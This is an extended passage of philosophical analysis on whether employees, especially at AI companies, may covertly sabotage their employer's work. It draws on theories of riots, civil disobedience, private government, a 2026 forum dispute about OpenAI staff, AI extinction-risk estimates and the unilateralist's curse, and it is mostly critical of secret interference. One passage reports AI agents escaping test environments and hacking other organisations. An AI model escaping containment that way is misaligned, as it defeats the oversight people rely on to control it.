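Brennan lets anyone defend anyone, whereas Avia Pasternak focuses on people who protect themselves against injustice in their own society. Her examples in *Political Rioting* (2018) include the 2015 Baltimore riots over the police killing of Freddie Gray and the 2005 riots in the French suburbs, according to the Diversity Reading List's summary. The French riots began after two youths hiding from the police died in an electrical substation. Pasternak judges riots by their necessity, chance of success and proportionality, and argues that some riots in real democracies could meet these standards.

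Pasternak (2026) calls one defence of violent protest "protective" because the violence aims to protect the basic interests of oppressed citizens. "Defensive" is not quite the right word, since rioters often start the violence. She also discusses the defences that violent protest gives wrongdoers what they deserve and that it is a fitting response to injustice. She compares all three with the leading justifications of legal punishment.

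Exclusion from ordinary politics is central to Pasternak's case. Marginalised people may have little access to official complaints procedures or even to peaceful protest, so violence can be necessary for them when it would not be for others. Doing nothing would also leave them to live with the indignity. Rioters' aims include expressing anger, holding the police to account and changing policy, and Pasternak cites evidence that riots can achieve some of this. She thinks police officers can be liable to protective harm because of the duties of their role, and ordinary citizens because of their part in the injustice. But she defends only nonlethal violence and damage to property.

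Pasternak allows only genuinely oppressed citizens to take part in riots. Carnes (2024), in *Privileged Citizens and the Right to Riot*, agrees that some riots are justified but rejects this restriction. The ordinary ethics of defence seems to support him. Tom is allowed to protect the landlord's brother without being a victim himself, so it would be odd if a comfortable citizen were not allowed to protect a persecuted neighbour.

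*Are the Oppressed Morally Entitled to Resort to Disruption and Violence?* offers a possible compromise. Starting from Rawls's political philosophy, it argues that people who do not suffer severe injustice should remain civil unless the oppressed authorise them to join the fight. Even then, they may pursue only the interests of the group that authorised them.

Authorisation matters when a defender can't assume that people want the help. Tom can safely assume that the brother doesn't want his arm broken, but residents of a poor neighbourhood may not want an outsider to wreck police equipment for them, since they will face the raids that follow. An outsider who acts in secret will find it hard to ask them, and harder still to show afterwards that they agreed. Pasternak's argument therefore supports people who are themselves shut out of politics much more strongly than it supports a well-connected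 professional who decides alone to act for them.

Some resistance has no realistic chance of success, so it is hard to call it necessary. Frowe suggests that victims may still fight back to defend their honour or dignity. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan objects that such resistance expresses honour without defending it, and Edmund Tweedy Flanigan treats futile resistance as a protest against being made a victim. Appeals to honour or protest do little to justify a secret slowdown that fails, since nobody knows that it happened.

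### Celikates on disobedience as self-government

The political theorist Robin Celikates rejects the liberal presumption against breaking the law. He and other radical democrats regard disobedience as a way for people to govern themselves and to counter institutions that have become rigid, and they think it needs no special moral excuse.

Celikates therefore drops most of Rawls's requirements. He points out that activists often have to prepare and carry out their actions in secret. Anonymity protects them and can also have symbolic force, as when a whole crowd wears Guy Fawkes masks. He even accepts some damage to property as civil. He still defines civil disobedience as an "intentionally unlawful and principled collective act of protest", by which people try to change norms, practices or institutions. They must also recognise some civic bond with their opponents, which rules out anything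 like a military campaign to destroy them.

Suppose thirty clerks in an immigration office secretly agree to break the law by no longer processing deportation orders, and send the newspapers an unsigned statement explaining why. Although they are anonymous, they are acting together and addressing the public, so they could meet Celikates's definition. A clerk who deliberately loses the files on her own and tells no one could not meet it, though she may still be right to do it for other reasons.

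The number of participants matters because the clerk who first has the idea must persuade twenty-nine colleagues who understand the work and are free to refuse. Some may point out that she has misread an order, or that delay will keep people in detention longer. This is a modest check compared with an election, but someone who acts alone does not have it.

A defender of the deportation policy could reply that thirty people are still very few, and that nobody elected them. The clerks can block the policy only because they happen to handle the files, so their success doesn't show how much public support they have, as the size of a crowd in a square would. If clerks who wanted harsher deportations used the same tactic, Celikates's supporters would probably call it an abuse of office.

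Radical democrats can answer that the policy was never adopted in a fully democratic way. The people facing deportation had no vote, although the decision affects them most, and disobedience may reopen a question that officials treat as settled. This answer is convincing when the clerks act with those people and say enough in public for others to argue back. It is weaker when a few insiders use their position to get a result they could not win by persuasion.

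William Smith, a more moderate democratic theorist, values civil disobedience because it can restart a stalled public debate and help citizens weigh competing claims. Unlike Brennan, neither Smith nor Celikates requires an imminent threat, but both expect disobedience to communicate something.

### Lai and Lim on who should pay

Correcting an injustice usually burdens someone. When protesters block a road, they may go to jail and commuters may lose a morning's pay, while the company they are protesting against carries on as usual. Ten-Herng Lai and Chong-Ming Lim consider this unfair and argue that the burden should fall on those responsible for the injustice, rather than always on activists and bystanders.

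In 2019 the climate group Extinction Rebellion disrupted the London Underground. Most of the passengers it delayed had done little to cause global warming and could not change the government's policy. Sabotaging a pipeline can instead place the burden on the company that profits from it. Lai and Lim conclude that an uncivil act can sometimes be fairer than a civil one.

The French environmental collective Les Soulèvements de la Terre similarly hopes to make projects such as quarry expansions so expensive that companies abandon them. In 2022, 200 of its activists invaded a cement plant whose owner wanted to expand its quarries. They cut cables, smashed windows and damaged construction equipment. The collective calls its sabotage "disarmament".

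The fairness argument suits covert interference better than Celikates's argument does, because a company can bear a burden without knowing who imposed it or why. It doesn't require an emergency either, but it does require a culpable target and a method that mainly affects that target. A hidden saboteur also gives up the persuasive force that Lai attributes to visible sacrifice in his work on costly signals.

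The main practical objection is that a company can pass the costs activists impose on it to other people. The cement company may raise its prices or lay off drivers. Lai and Lim could reply that lawful pressure has the same defect, since a successful boycott also threatens jobs, and that activists should choose the fairest available option. This is reasonable, but it requires activists to find out who will bear the costs.

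Imagine a fitter at the cement works who secretly damages a kiln. The owner pays for a new part, but the other fitters work through the night to install it, and the foreman suspects the newest of them. The saboteur bears none of this burden as long as he stays hidden. Fairness may mean that he shouldn't bear the whole burden of opposing the quarry, but it can hardly mean that the other fitters should bear his share.

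Even if the owner ought to pay, the fitter may not be entitled to make him. A tax evader owes money to the public, but his neighbour still may not take it from his house. Lai and Lim's argument works better for choosing a target once there is some other good reason to interfere. To find that reason, activists would have to return to something like the ethics of defence. Scheuerman, who treats symbolic vandalism more leniently than sabotage, thinks that disruptive damage to property should typically be a last resort. He also thinks that it should be discriminating and proportionate, and that activists should reduce any danger to human life and ideally eliminate it. The fitter would at least have to be sure that nobody will be near the kiln when it fails.

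## Whether theories about the state apply to a private employer

The philosophy of disobedience is mostly about people disobeying their state, which hardly anyone chooses. People are born under its laws, and moving abroad to escape them is expensive and often impossible. The fitter at the cement works, by contrast, applied for his job. Like other employees, he signed a contract, draws a salary and can resign.

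The difference between a state and a private employer can support either side. A defender of covert resistance can say that nobody elected the company, so its rules lack the authority of democratic law. A critic can say that the employee gave her word and can quit, so she has less excuse for deceiving people than a citizen has. These arguments are compatible, because the first is about whether the employer has a right to be obeyed and the second is about what the employee owes to people she has dealt with.

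### Nobody voted for the company

The liberal argument for disobeying openly assumes a government chosen by voters, and a company has no voters. Rawls designed his theory for disobedience to "legitimately established democratic authority" and said it did not apply to other forms of government. An engineer who secretly slows a product launch overrules executives, who don't claim to speak for citizens. Delmas's account of what is wrong with leaking state secrets doesn't apply to companies either, because it depends on citizens having decided together who may control those secrets.

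However, companies operate under laws that voters can change. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015), in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*, lists many ways US law restrains employers. Employers may not discriminate by race, gender, religion or age. They must pay most employees a minimum wage, pay extra for more than forty hours a week, and bargain in good faith with unions. A saboteur therefore can't treat everything inside the company as beyond democratic control.

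Matters on which the law is silent are harder to judge. If a legislature debated a ban on some product and rejected it, an employee who secretly enforces her own ban overrides that decision, even though the product belongs to a private firm. If no legislature has considered the product, there is no decision to override, and neither the employee nor the company can claim democratic support.

### The promise and its limits

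Consent is a weak explanation of why citizens should obey the state, because so few of them ever gave it. Some philosophers have argued that people consent tacitly by staying in the country. David Hume replied in the eighteenth century that this is like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. An employee can't use this reply, because she knowingly signed a contract.

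An employee promises to do certain work with reasonable care, but not to share management's opinions or to help with a serious wrong. Suppose a translator at a shipping firm discovers that the safety certificates her manager wants her to translate are forged. Her contract doesn't entitle him to that work, and she may refuse it.

Suppose she accepts the job and deliberately translates the certificates so badly that the port will reject them. She had no duty to translate them properly, but she needs a further reason to pretend that she has. She might have one if the manager would otherwise give the certificates to somebody else and a ship would sail with faulty lifeboats. The crew's need for protection would then have to be strong enough to justify deceiving people.

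The translator is also taking wages for work she isn't doing. The manager can hardly complain that she didn't produce a forgery. But if most of the firm's business is honest and she starts doing all her work badly, the firm has a fair complaint. Giving her salary to charity would show that she wasn't motivated by money, but the firm would still have paid for work it didn't get.

A citizen who hides a fugitive lies mainly to the police, whereas an employee who fakes effort has to mislead the colleagues he works with every day. Those colleagues didn't choose the project and may do extra work to help him catch up, and some may privately share his objections. Even if the company's wrongdoing releases him from his promises to the company, it is hard to see how it releases him from the ordinary duty to be honest with his colleagues.

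### Employers as private governments

Anderson rejects the idea that employment is simply a bargain between free parties. She counts employers as governments because they give people orders and can punish those who disobey. She distinguishes public governments, which give the people they rule a say in how they are governed, from private governments, under which "the rules are not up for debate" (*New Yorker* review, quoted in emptywheel's blog series *Freedom and Equality*, 2019). Most workplaces are private governments in this sense.

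According to Cetty's *Talking About Private Government*, an essay on economists' objections to this account, Anderson likens the power that bosses hold over most workers in liberal countries, including the United States, to the rule of a communist dictatorship. In her view, these workers have almost no say over their conditions, their employers often watch and punish what they do outside work, and only a small minority can realistically leave.

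The usual objection to applying these theories to employers is that workers can leave a bad boss. Elizabeth Anderson replies that nearly all employers are dictatorships, so a choice between them hardly amounts to freedom, according to the notes for the podcast interview *Guest Elizabeth Anderson on Private Government (Part One)*. Quitting is also the worst thing most workers can do to an employer, and it usually hurts the worker more.

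Liberals and labour radicals already disagreed about this in the nineteenth century. Liberals called wage work free labour because either side could refuse the job or end it, while labour radicals called it wage slavery because workers took orders all day. Abraham Lincoln still thought of wage work as a stage in life, in which a penniless beginner would save up for tools or land and then work for himself. As large factories replaced small workshops, fewer people could do that, and workers who left one boss increasingly had to find another.

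If an employer is an undemocratic government, resisting it looks more like protesting in an authoritarian state than defying a fair vote. The political theorist Michael Walzer made this comparison in a 1969 essay, "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority". His main example was the sit-down strikes by American car workers in 1936 and 1937. The strikers stopped work but stayed in the factory so the company could not bring in replacements. Most sit-down strikers of the period wanted employers to recognise their unions, which a 1935 law had given them the right to form.

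Walzer thought such a strike could count as civil disobedience even though it was coercive and sometimes violent. The strikers had good evidence that conditions were repressive, and they had exhausted the formal ways of complaining. They used little force, mostly in self-defence, and kept offering to negotiate. They also proposed more democratic ways of making decisions at work, so they were not just trying to seize power for themselves.

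The US Supreme Court was less sympathetic, ruling in 1939 that the Fansteel company could refuse to take back sit-down strikers even though the company had itself broken labour law. When students began occupying segregated lunch counters in 1960, officials in the South cited this ruling against them. The students' lawyers argued that the sit-ins were free expression in support of equal rights and did not challenge private property. Rawls developed his theory with the civil rights movement in mind, and it similarly concentrates on basic liberties and leaves out factory occupations. The lack of a liberal theory of disobedience at work therefore partly reflects which protests philosophers were thinking about, and doesn't show that political ideas are irrelevant there.

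This is the best argument for applying theories about the state to employers, but it supports open resistance much more than covert resistance. A manager could see who was occupying the factory and ask what they wanted. Someone who secretly slows a project makes no demand that the company could meet. He also makes a decision that affects his colleagues and perhaps the public without any of them being able to debate it, which is what Anderson objects to in employers.

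AI researchers are also unusual victims of private government, if they are victims at all. Many are well paid and could find other work, so they belong to the small minority of employees who can realistically leave. They usually object to what the company might do to other people, not to their own treatment.

People outside the company can't escape its effects by resigning. If criminals use its model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed even though they never signed a contract with the company. An engineer's freedom to quit may answer a complaint about her own job, but it doesn't protect the patients. Their position strengthens the case for somebody to restrain the company, but it doesn't settle whether she may do so secretly, since the patients didn't choose her either.

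### Working to rule

Unions have long had ways of withholding effort without leaving the job. Employees who work to rule do only what their contracts require and follow every slow procedure that people normally ignore. In an overtime ban, employees refuse to work beyond their contracted hours. The law varies between countries, but employees who join an overtime ban are usually well protected because they aren't breaking their contracts.

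A go-slow is riskier because workers deliberately produce less than they could, and employers sometimes dismiss them for it. In the 1970s, managers at the Ford plant in Dagenham, England, raised the speed of the production line from 18 to 21 feet a minute. The workers thought this second increase was unfair, so they slowed down, and Ford returned the line to 18 feet a minute.

Ford's managers knew who was working slowly and why, so they could end the dispute by conceding. If each worker had slowed down privately and blamed a sore back, the managers might have brought in a doctor or hired younger men. Because the workers acted openly, the go-slow was a form of bargaining and nobody had to lie.

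A worker can still do the minimum without announcing it. People don't have to tell their employers every time they lose enthusiasm, and someone who stops volunteering for extra tasks isn't deceiving anyone. She is deceiving people if she says she is doing her best, or lets her manager promise a customer something she knows she won't finish.

The minimum a contract requires is easier to identify in some jobs than in others. The English railwaymen whose case reached the Court of Appeal in 1972 had a rule book, but a researcher's job depends largely on judgement, and no contract specifies how many good ideas she must have. If she keeps her best idea to herself, even she may not know whether she has broken her contract or only withheld a favour.

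Goodwill can also protect the public. Suppose a researcher following a safety test plan to the letter notices an odd result that the plan doesn't cover. If she ignores it because nobody told her to investigate, she has perhaps only worked to rule, but the people who will use the model were relying on her to do more.

### The 2026 dispute about staying at OpenAI

In March 2026, users of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common subject, argued about whether OpenAI employees should quietly stop doing good work. The argument began with a post by a user who was angry that OpenAI had agreed to work with the US military on terms that its rival Anthropic had refused. According to this user, Anthropic wanted a human involved in the decisions of autonomous weapons, whereas OpenAI's contract required only as much human oversight as the law did. The user feared that the government could declare anything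 it wanted legal.

The author thought that OpenAI's staff only had a duty to stop doing their jobs well, and that people who said they had to quit were asking too much. The author argued that cancelled subscriptions would make little difference, because most of OpenAI's money came from investors. Employees had little to lose, since an engineer whom OpenAI dismissed could easily find another job during an AI boom.

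That last point is a problem for the author's argument. If an engineer would lose so little by being fired, she would also lose little by resigning, which she could do without deceiving anyone. To recommend staying, the author needed to show that a bad employee does more good than an unfilled position. Some users offered reasons to think so, for example that someone who stays might become a whistleblower or gain enough influence to change the company's course.

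Many of the replies were hostile. Several users said that resigning was the honest course and should come long before sabotage. One of them had protested outside OpenAI's offices over the danger of human extinction, so would be hard to accuse of underestimating the stakes. This user complained that the author treated quitting as a bigger step than giving up one's honour.

#### What an employee has agreed to

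The same critic argued that every contract contains an unwritten clause in which each side promises that it isn't trying to harm the other. Without that clause, people would have to put so much effort into protecting themselves that many agreements would not be worth making.

Another user replied that employees agree to do particular work for pay, not to advance whatever the chief executive thinks is good for the company. This user felt loyal to colleagues but not necessarily to the firm. In this user's view, people write contracts to spell out what they owe each other so that they don't have to rely on unspoken expectations.

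The critic answered that some companies, probably including OpenAI, recruit people who believe in a mission. But OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) benefits all of humanity. An employee who thinks a military contract betrays that mission could claim to be more faithful to it than the managers are.

The second user is right that a job doesn't require devotion, but that only justifies working to rule. A company can accept that its staff work for the money and still expect them not to undermine the work secretly, and most employees would expect the same honesty from the company. An appeal to the mission gives an employee a reason to object, but not a reason to hide her objection from colleagues who joined for the same mission.

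#### Trust after a secret betrayal

One user once considered joining OpenAI to do a bad job there. The user thought this might be just barely ethical but decided against it because the likely benefit was too small. Turning against an employer after joining in good faith seemed much worse to the user, except perhaps if the fate of the world were at stake and the user were far more certain. Anyone who learned of it would have to wonder whether years of honest dealing with that person had meant anything.

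Taking a job in order to sabotage it is not obviously better than deciding on sabotage after being hired, because it involves making a false promise on the first day. An employee who changes his mind later made his promise sincerely. Brennan permits taking a post under false pretences, but only to stop grave injustices.

The worry about trust also seems to apply only if the employee is caught. The user replied that a secret betrayal makes it harder for the person who commits it to enter fully into later agreements, but that is a guess about psychology, and people differ. A better reply is that the practice can destroy trust even if nobody discovers a particular case. Once people publicly recommend secret disloyalty, employers have reason to suspect anyone who shares their worries about AI, including those who would never act on the advice.

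A related argument was that it is easy to claim to care about all of humanity but very hard to prove it, so other people judge you largely by whether you keep your agreements. Someone who breaks them for humanity's sake is asking others to trust intentions that nobody can check.

#### Whether OpenAI broke its promise first

The author's strongest argument was that OpenAI had broken faith before any employee did. It began as a philanthropic project with a charter and a board that were supposed to serve humanity, but it became a profit-making business and was now working for the military. People had worked there for years on the understanding that it was a philanthropic project.

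The author compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. When they play many times, punishing cheating can help keep the players honest. The author thought that an employee who kept cooperating with a company that had already cheated was letting it win.

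Another user pointed out that players sometimes cheat by accident, or seem to have cheated when they haven't. Two players who always retaliate can then get stuck punishing each other, and each will feel that the other keeps betraying them. Retaliation also works badly when it is secret, because a player who doesn't know he has been punished has no reason to behave better.

The critic who had defended the unwritten clause conceded that OpenAI's broken promises were a legitimate point, but said that anyone proposing sabotage had to set out the evidence that OpenAI had broken them. Even with that evidence, it matters who received the promise. An engineer who joined in the early years may have taken a lower salary because she believed in the charter. One who joined long after OpenAI became a business knew what it was and has much less to complain about himself. A broken promise normally releases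 the other party from their side of the agreement, but it doesn't usually entitle them to keep taking the benefits while pretending to do their part.

*OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions*, an earlier post on another forum, makes the same complaint but reaches a different conclusion. It says that protecting goodwill no longer made sense once OpenAI had violated its charter, and that critics should "ratchet up pressure from the outside", which could mean holding the company legally liable for harm. Such pressure can be as hostile as sabotage, but OpenAI can see it and respond.

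#### Refusing openly and pretending to help

Some users tried to identify the parts of the proposal they could accept. One distinguished working to rule, or openly stopping work, from corporate sabotage. The user thought that the first required no outright lies and was probably justified if the employer was evil, but doubted that going further was justified, at least in this case. But the user also thought that employees could obstruct a company very effectively without outright lies, and that this should probably be allowed. That exception is too generous, because people can deceive each other without saying anything false, for example by pretending to try hard in front of a colleague.

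The distinction matters even more when the customer is an elected government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that he would rather power rest with a democratically elected government than with unelected private companies. The post's author objected that this reasoning would let a government demand any service from any company, or even make citizens spy on their neighbours. Another user thought the objection was unfair to Altman, who had also publicly defended Anthropic against a government threat to blacklist it.

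The author is right that voters don't decide what every engineer must build. A company can decline a military contract, and an engineer can refuse to work on one, without overruling anybody. But an engineer who stays and secretly weakens a system the government has bought overrules the officials who will rely on it, because it doesn't work as they think. The argument that nobody elected the company doesn't help her in that case.

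Employees could also object openly. On March 10, 2026, Fortune reported that employees of Google and OpenAI were backing Anthropic in its legal fight over the military use of AI.

### When resignation is enough

The advice to resign is less useful when leaving is difficult. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to promise never to criticise the company, and so risked losing equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a forum post from that period. Willison (2024) quotes a description of the agreement containing that promise, which also barred former employees from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

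Under those terms, employees who left were not free to speak out. This weakens the argument that an honest person simply resigns, because the company had made it very expensive to resign and speak out, which is the most useful kind of resignation. But it is a better excuse for anonymous disclosure than for secret interference, since the agreement took away the chance to warn people. The excuse has also become weaker. *OpenAI Fallout* reports that the company later said it was releasing former employees from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual, and that some of them confirmed it had told them so. Resigning is still much harder for some employees than for others. A senior researcher with several job offers can leave tomorrow, while a colleague whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country.

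The details of the promise also matter. An employee who agreed to work on medical software can fairly object if the company moves her to weapons, but one who knowingly joined a weapons team can't say the company misled him about the work. He can still change his mind and leave, but if he wants to stay and secretly interfere, he has to justify breaking a promise he made knowing what it involved.

Resigning may not end an employee's part in the harm, even if she can leave freely and easily, because the company keeps everything she has already built. If she designed the part of a system that she now thinks is dangerous, she may owe people a warning as well as her resignation.

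Resigning is enough if the employee's duty is only to stop taking part in the harm. If she has to prevent it, resigning may achieve nothing, because the company can hire someone with fewer scruples. The LessWrong users also disagreed about what leaving would achieve. Some thought a weaker OpenAI would leave the field to less careful rivals. Another argued that powerful AI would take longer to arrive if the leading companies worked less well, just as a race would have a slower winning time if two of the three fastest runners were barred.

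Resignations could have either effect, just as secret slowdowns could. An employee who wants to justify staying therefore has to show that interfering from inside would prevent more harm than leaving would, and that the difference is large enough to justify the deception. Employees with the rarest skills will find this hardest to show. If only one engineer understands how a system works, the company may need months to replace her, and she can cause that delay by resigning, without lying to anyone.

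## Acting alone when the danger is disputed

When burglars took the FBI's files in 1971, the bureau was already running its secret programme against political groups. Most cases in the literature on disobedience also involve a wrong that has already begun, and philosophers argue about how people may respond to it. Many AI employees fear something that may never happen, and experts disagree about how likely it is. If they resist covertly and are mistaken, they will have deceived their colleagues, and perhaps wrecked useful work, for nothing.

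### Hubinger's estimate and its critics

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems follow human goals and values), publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He considers the risk from existing models low but worries about later systems that improve themselves. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system.

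Many other researchers give similar figures. In a 2022 survey described in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked about this happening specifically because humanity lost control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers, since losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction and so shouldn't get the higher figure. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance. These surveys show that the worry is common among experts, but they don't measure the danger itself. In *The problem with P(doom)*,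 Harford (2026) mocks the habit of answering such a complicated question with a made-up number.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the best-known sceptics, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they don't offer a lower estimate of the danger. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of this transformation more than the models' abilities will. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume, but in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and they think society most neglects resilience.

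Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, had written about the danger of losing control of AI two months earlier. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) discussed cases in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they recommended human oversight and monitoring, AI systems that defend against attacks by other AI systems, and plans for restoring essential services, in addition to alignment.

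Both sides think advanced AI is dangerous, but they disagree about what besides alignment could prevent a catastrophe if a powerful system misbehaves. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is terrifying if only alignment could protect us, and less so if power companies and governments can also block an attack or recover from it.

Someone who thinks alignment is the only protection has a reason to delay new models until researchers have solved it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be more like electricity or the internet. An engineer who secretly cripples a model that finds security flaws might delay a dangerous system or deprive hospitals of a tool for protecting their computers.

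### Whether imposing a risk is an injustice

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would still say that the man wronged him, because nobody has the right to gamble with another person's life like that. If so, a company that exposes people to a grave danger may be wronging them today, even if the catastrophe never comes. An AI employee's complaint is then closer to the classic cases than it first appears.

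Some risks don't wrong the people exposed to them. We accept that drivers endanger pedestrians because the risk to each pedestrian is small, nearly everyone benefits from the roads, and voters can change the traffic laws. A 10% chance of extinction is a far larger risk. AI might bring almost everyone large benefits, such as new medicines, and its developers would die in the catastrophe too, so they aren't much like the man with the revolver. But a surgeon who thinks an operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient still needs the patient's consent.

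People can't consent to a danger that the experts have played down. A defender of the companies might say that the public has accepted the risk of AI by not forbidding it, since voters could regulate AI as they regulate driving, but this defence is weak if the public doesn't know what the companies know. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private.

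Imposing a large risk of death on people who have had no say is therefore a serious injustice if the risk is real. But informed people disagree about whether AI poses such a risk, whereas the odds in Russian roulette are known. An employee's case may therefore meet Rawls's requirement that the injustice be serious without meeting his requirement that it be clear.

She also can't treat Hubinger's figure as the risk from her own project. It covers everything every AI developer might do over ten years, and he thinks today's models contribute little to it.

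### How sure a person must be

People can be justified in trying to prevent a disaster even if they think it is unlikely. If a railway engineer believes there is a 10% chance that a bridge will collapse under the next train, she should stop the train. Stopping it does the passengers little harm and is certain to keep them off the bridge. An employee who secretly slows an AI project can rarely say that doing so will cause little harm or that it is certain to prevent the danger.

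If her slowdown reduced the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9.99%, it would save an average of 800,000 of the about 8 billion people alive, which seems to justify almost any amount of lying to colleagues. But if the delay let a less careful rival take the lead, and the chance rose to 10.01%, the same calculation would give 800,000 lives lost. To know which would happen, she would have to predict the direction of an effect far too small for anyone to measure. High stakes make good evidence about the act's effects more important, and they can't make up for having none.

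So besides being sure of the danger, she needs good grounds for thinking that her act will reduce it and that nothing less harmful would work as well. Frowe's allowance for reasonable mistakes helps her only if she has used the available time to check.

It also matters why other people disagree with her. If she has seen a failed safety test that Kapoor and his colleagues haven't, she has a reason to trust her own judgement over theirs, but an equally good reason to get the result to somebody who can assess it. If they have seen everything she has and still disagree, she needs an explanation of where they went wrong.

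The evidence should also be stronger when an act is harder to check and undo. A reasonable suspicion is enough for a confidential report to a regulator, who can investigate it and drop it. A leak to a newspaper needs stronger evidence, since nobody can take back a published story. Secret damage needs the strongest evidence, because nobody will review the decision afterwards.

Sincere experts have acted alone on dangers they misjudged. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he feared Germany was working on a bomb. According to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later joined the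 Manhattan Project, and left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat correctly assumed that other scientists could release the same information. Bostrom and colleagues argue that when several parties can each act alone, the outcome is biased toward action. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays, which cools the planet for everyone.

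The "unilateralist's curse" is a bias that arises when any one member of a group can act without the others. Whether the act happens then depends on the person with the highest opinion of it. If the act is in fact harmful, that person is also the most mistaken. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Nobody has to be selfish or foolish for this to happen. The bias appears even in a model where everyone wants what is best for all and is as likely to underestimate the value of the act as to overestimate it.

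Suppose ten employees of an AI company each have the access needed to carry out some secret act, and that the act would do more harm than good. Each of them considers it alone and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. Each therefore has a 90% chance of getting it right. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

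1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Each employee is quite reliable, but the harmful act will probably happen. If fifty people had access, it would be almost certain. But if the act required three of the ten to agree, the chance would fall to about 7%.

The curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can spoil something the others want. Bostrom and colleagues mention the permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of whom can veto a resolution. Covert interference is a veto of this kind. Dozens of people may work on a model, and if each is willing to sabotage it on their own judgement, whether it is sabotaged depends on the most pessimistic of them.

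### When colleagues make the same mistake

The 65% figure holds only if the ten employees make their mistakes independently, but real colleagues read the same internal reports and talk to the same people. If all ten rely on a single safety test with a 10% chance of misleading them, they will all be wrong together or not at all. The chance that at least one person acts then falls to 10%, but the chance that three people agree to act is now also 10%.

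The table shows both extremes and a case between them, in which half of each person's 10% chance of error comes from a shared report and the rest from separate mistakes.

| Source of errors | At least one acts | At least three agree | At least six agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 65% | 7% | 0.01% |
| Half shared | 45% | 6% | 5% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When colleagues share errors, one of them is less likely to be mistaken alone, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. A majority is almost never wrong when people err independently, but it is wrong about one time in twenty when half of the error is shared. Adding more colleagues with the same information would barely lower that rate.

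AI safety researchers probably share some errors, because many of them read the same arguments and chose their jobs for similar reasons. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Senior staff may know more, or the company may promote people who think this way. The academics in the 2024 survey offer a partial check, since most of them don't work for the companies. But they may have read the same arguments. An employee looking for a second opinion would learn most from a competent person who doesn't share her outlook.

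### What secrecy hides

An employee who keeps her plan to herself can't find out who else has considered it and decided against it. That information could matter a great deal. Suppose an act is equally likely to be helpful or harmful before anyone studies it, and that she and her colleagues each judge such acts correctly 90% of the time. She concludes that it would help, so there is a 90% chance she is right. If she then learns that an equally reliable colleague separately reached the opposite conclusion, the chance drops to 50%. With two such colleagues, it drops to 10%.

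If everyone thinks in secret, she never hears from those colleagues and keeps believing that she is probably right. Even if she knew that they had done nothing, she might not know why. They may have thought the act was harmful, or they may have approved of it but feared losing their jobs, in which case their inaction would not be evidence of whether the act was a good idea.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest ways to allow for this. The simplest is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. They held to the agreement until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

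People who can't consult one another can still correct for the curse by assuming that they are the outlier. In one version of the model, if only one person could act, she should do so whenever she estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms. If four people could act, each should do so only if she estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms by at least the typical error in their estimates. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, so the paper also offers a rough rule that a person should act only if she thinks most of the people able to act would vote for it.

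An AI employee could easily misapply this rule by confusing agreement about the danger with agreement about what to do. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. An employee would be making this mistake if she concluded from the letter that her colleagues would support a secret slowdown, because they asked publicly for industry-wide measures. Many of them might be appalled to learn that a colleague was corrupting their work.

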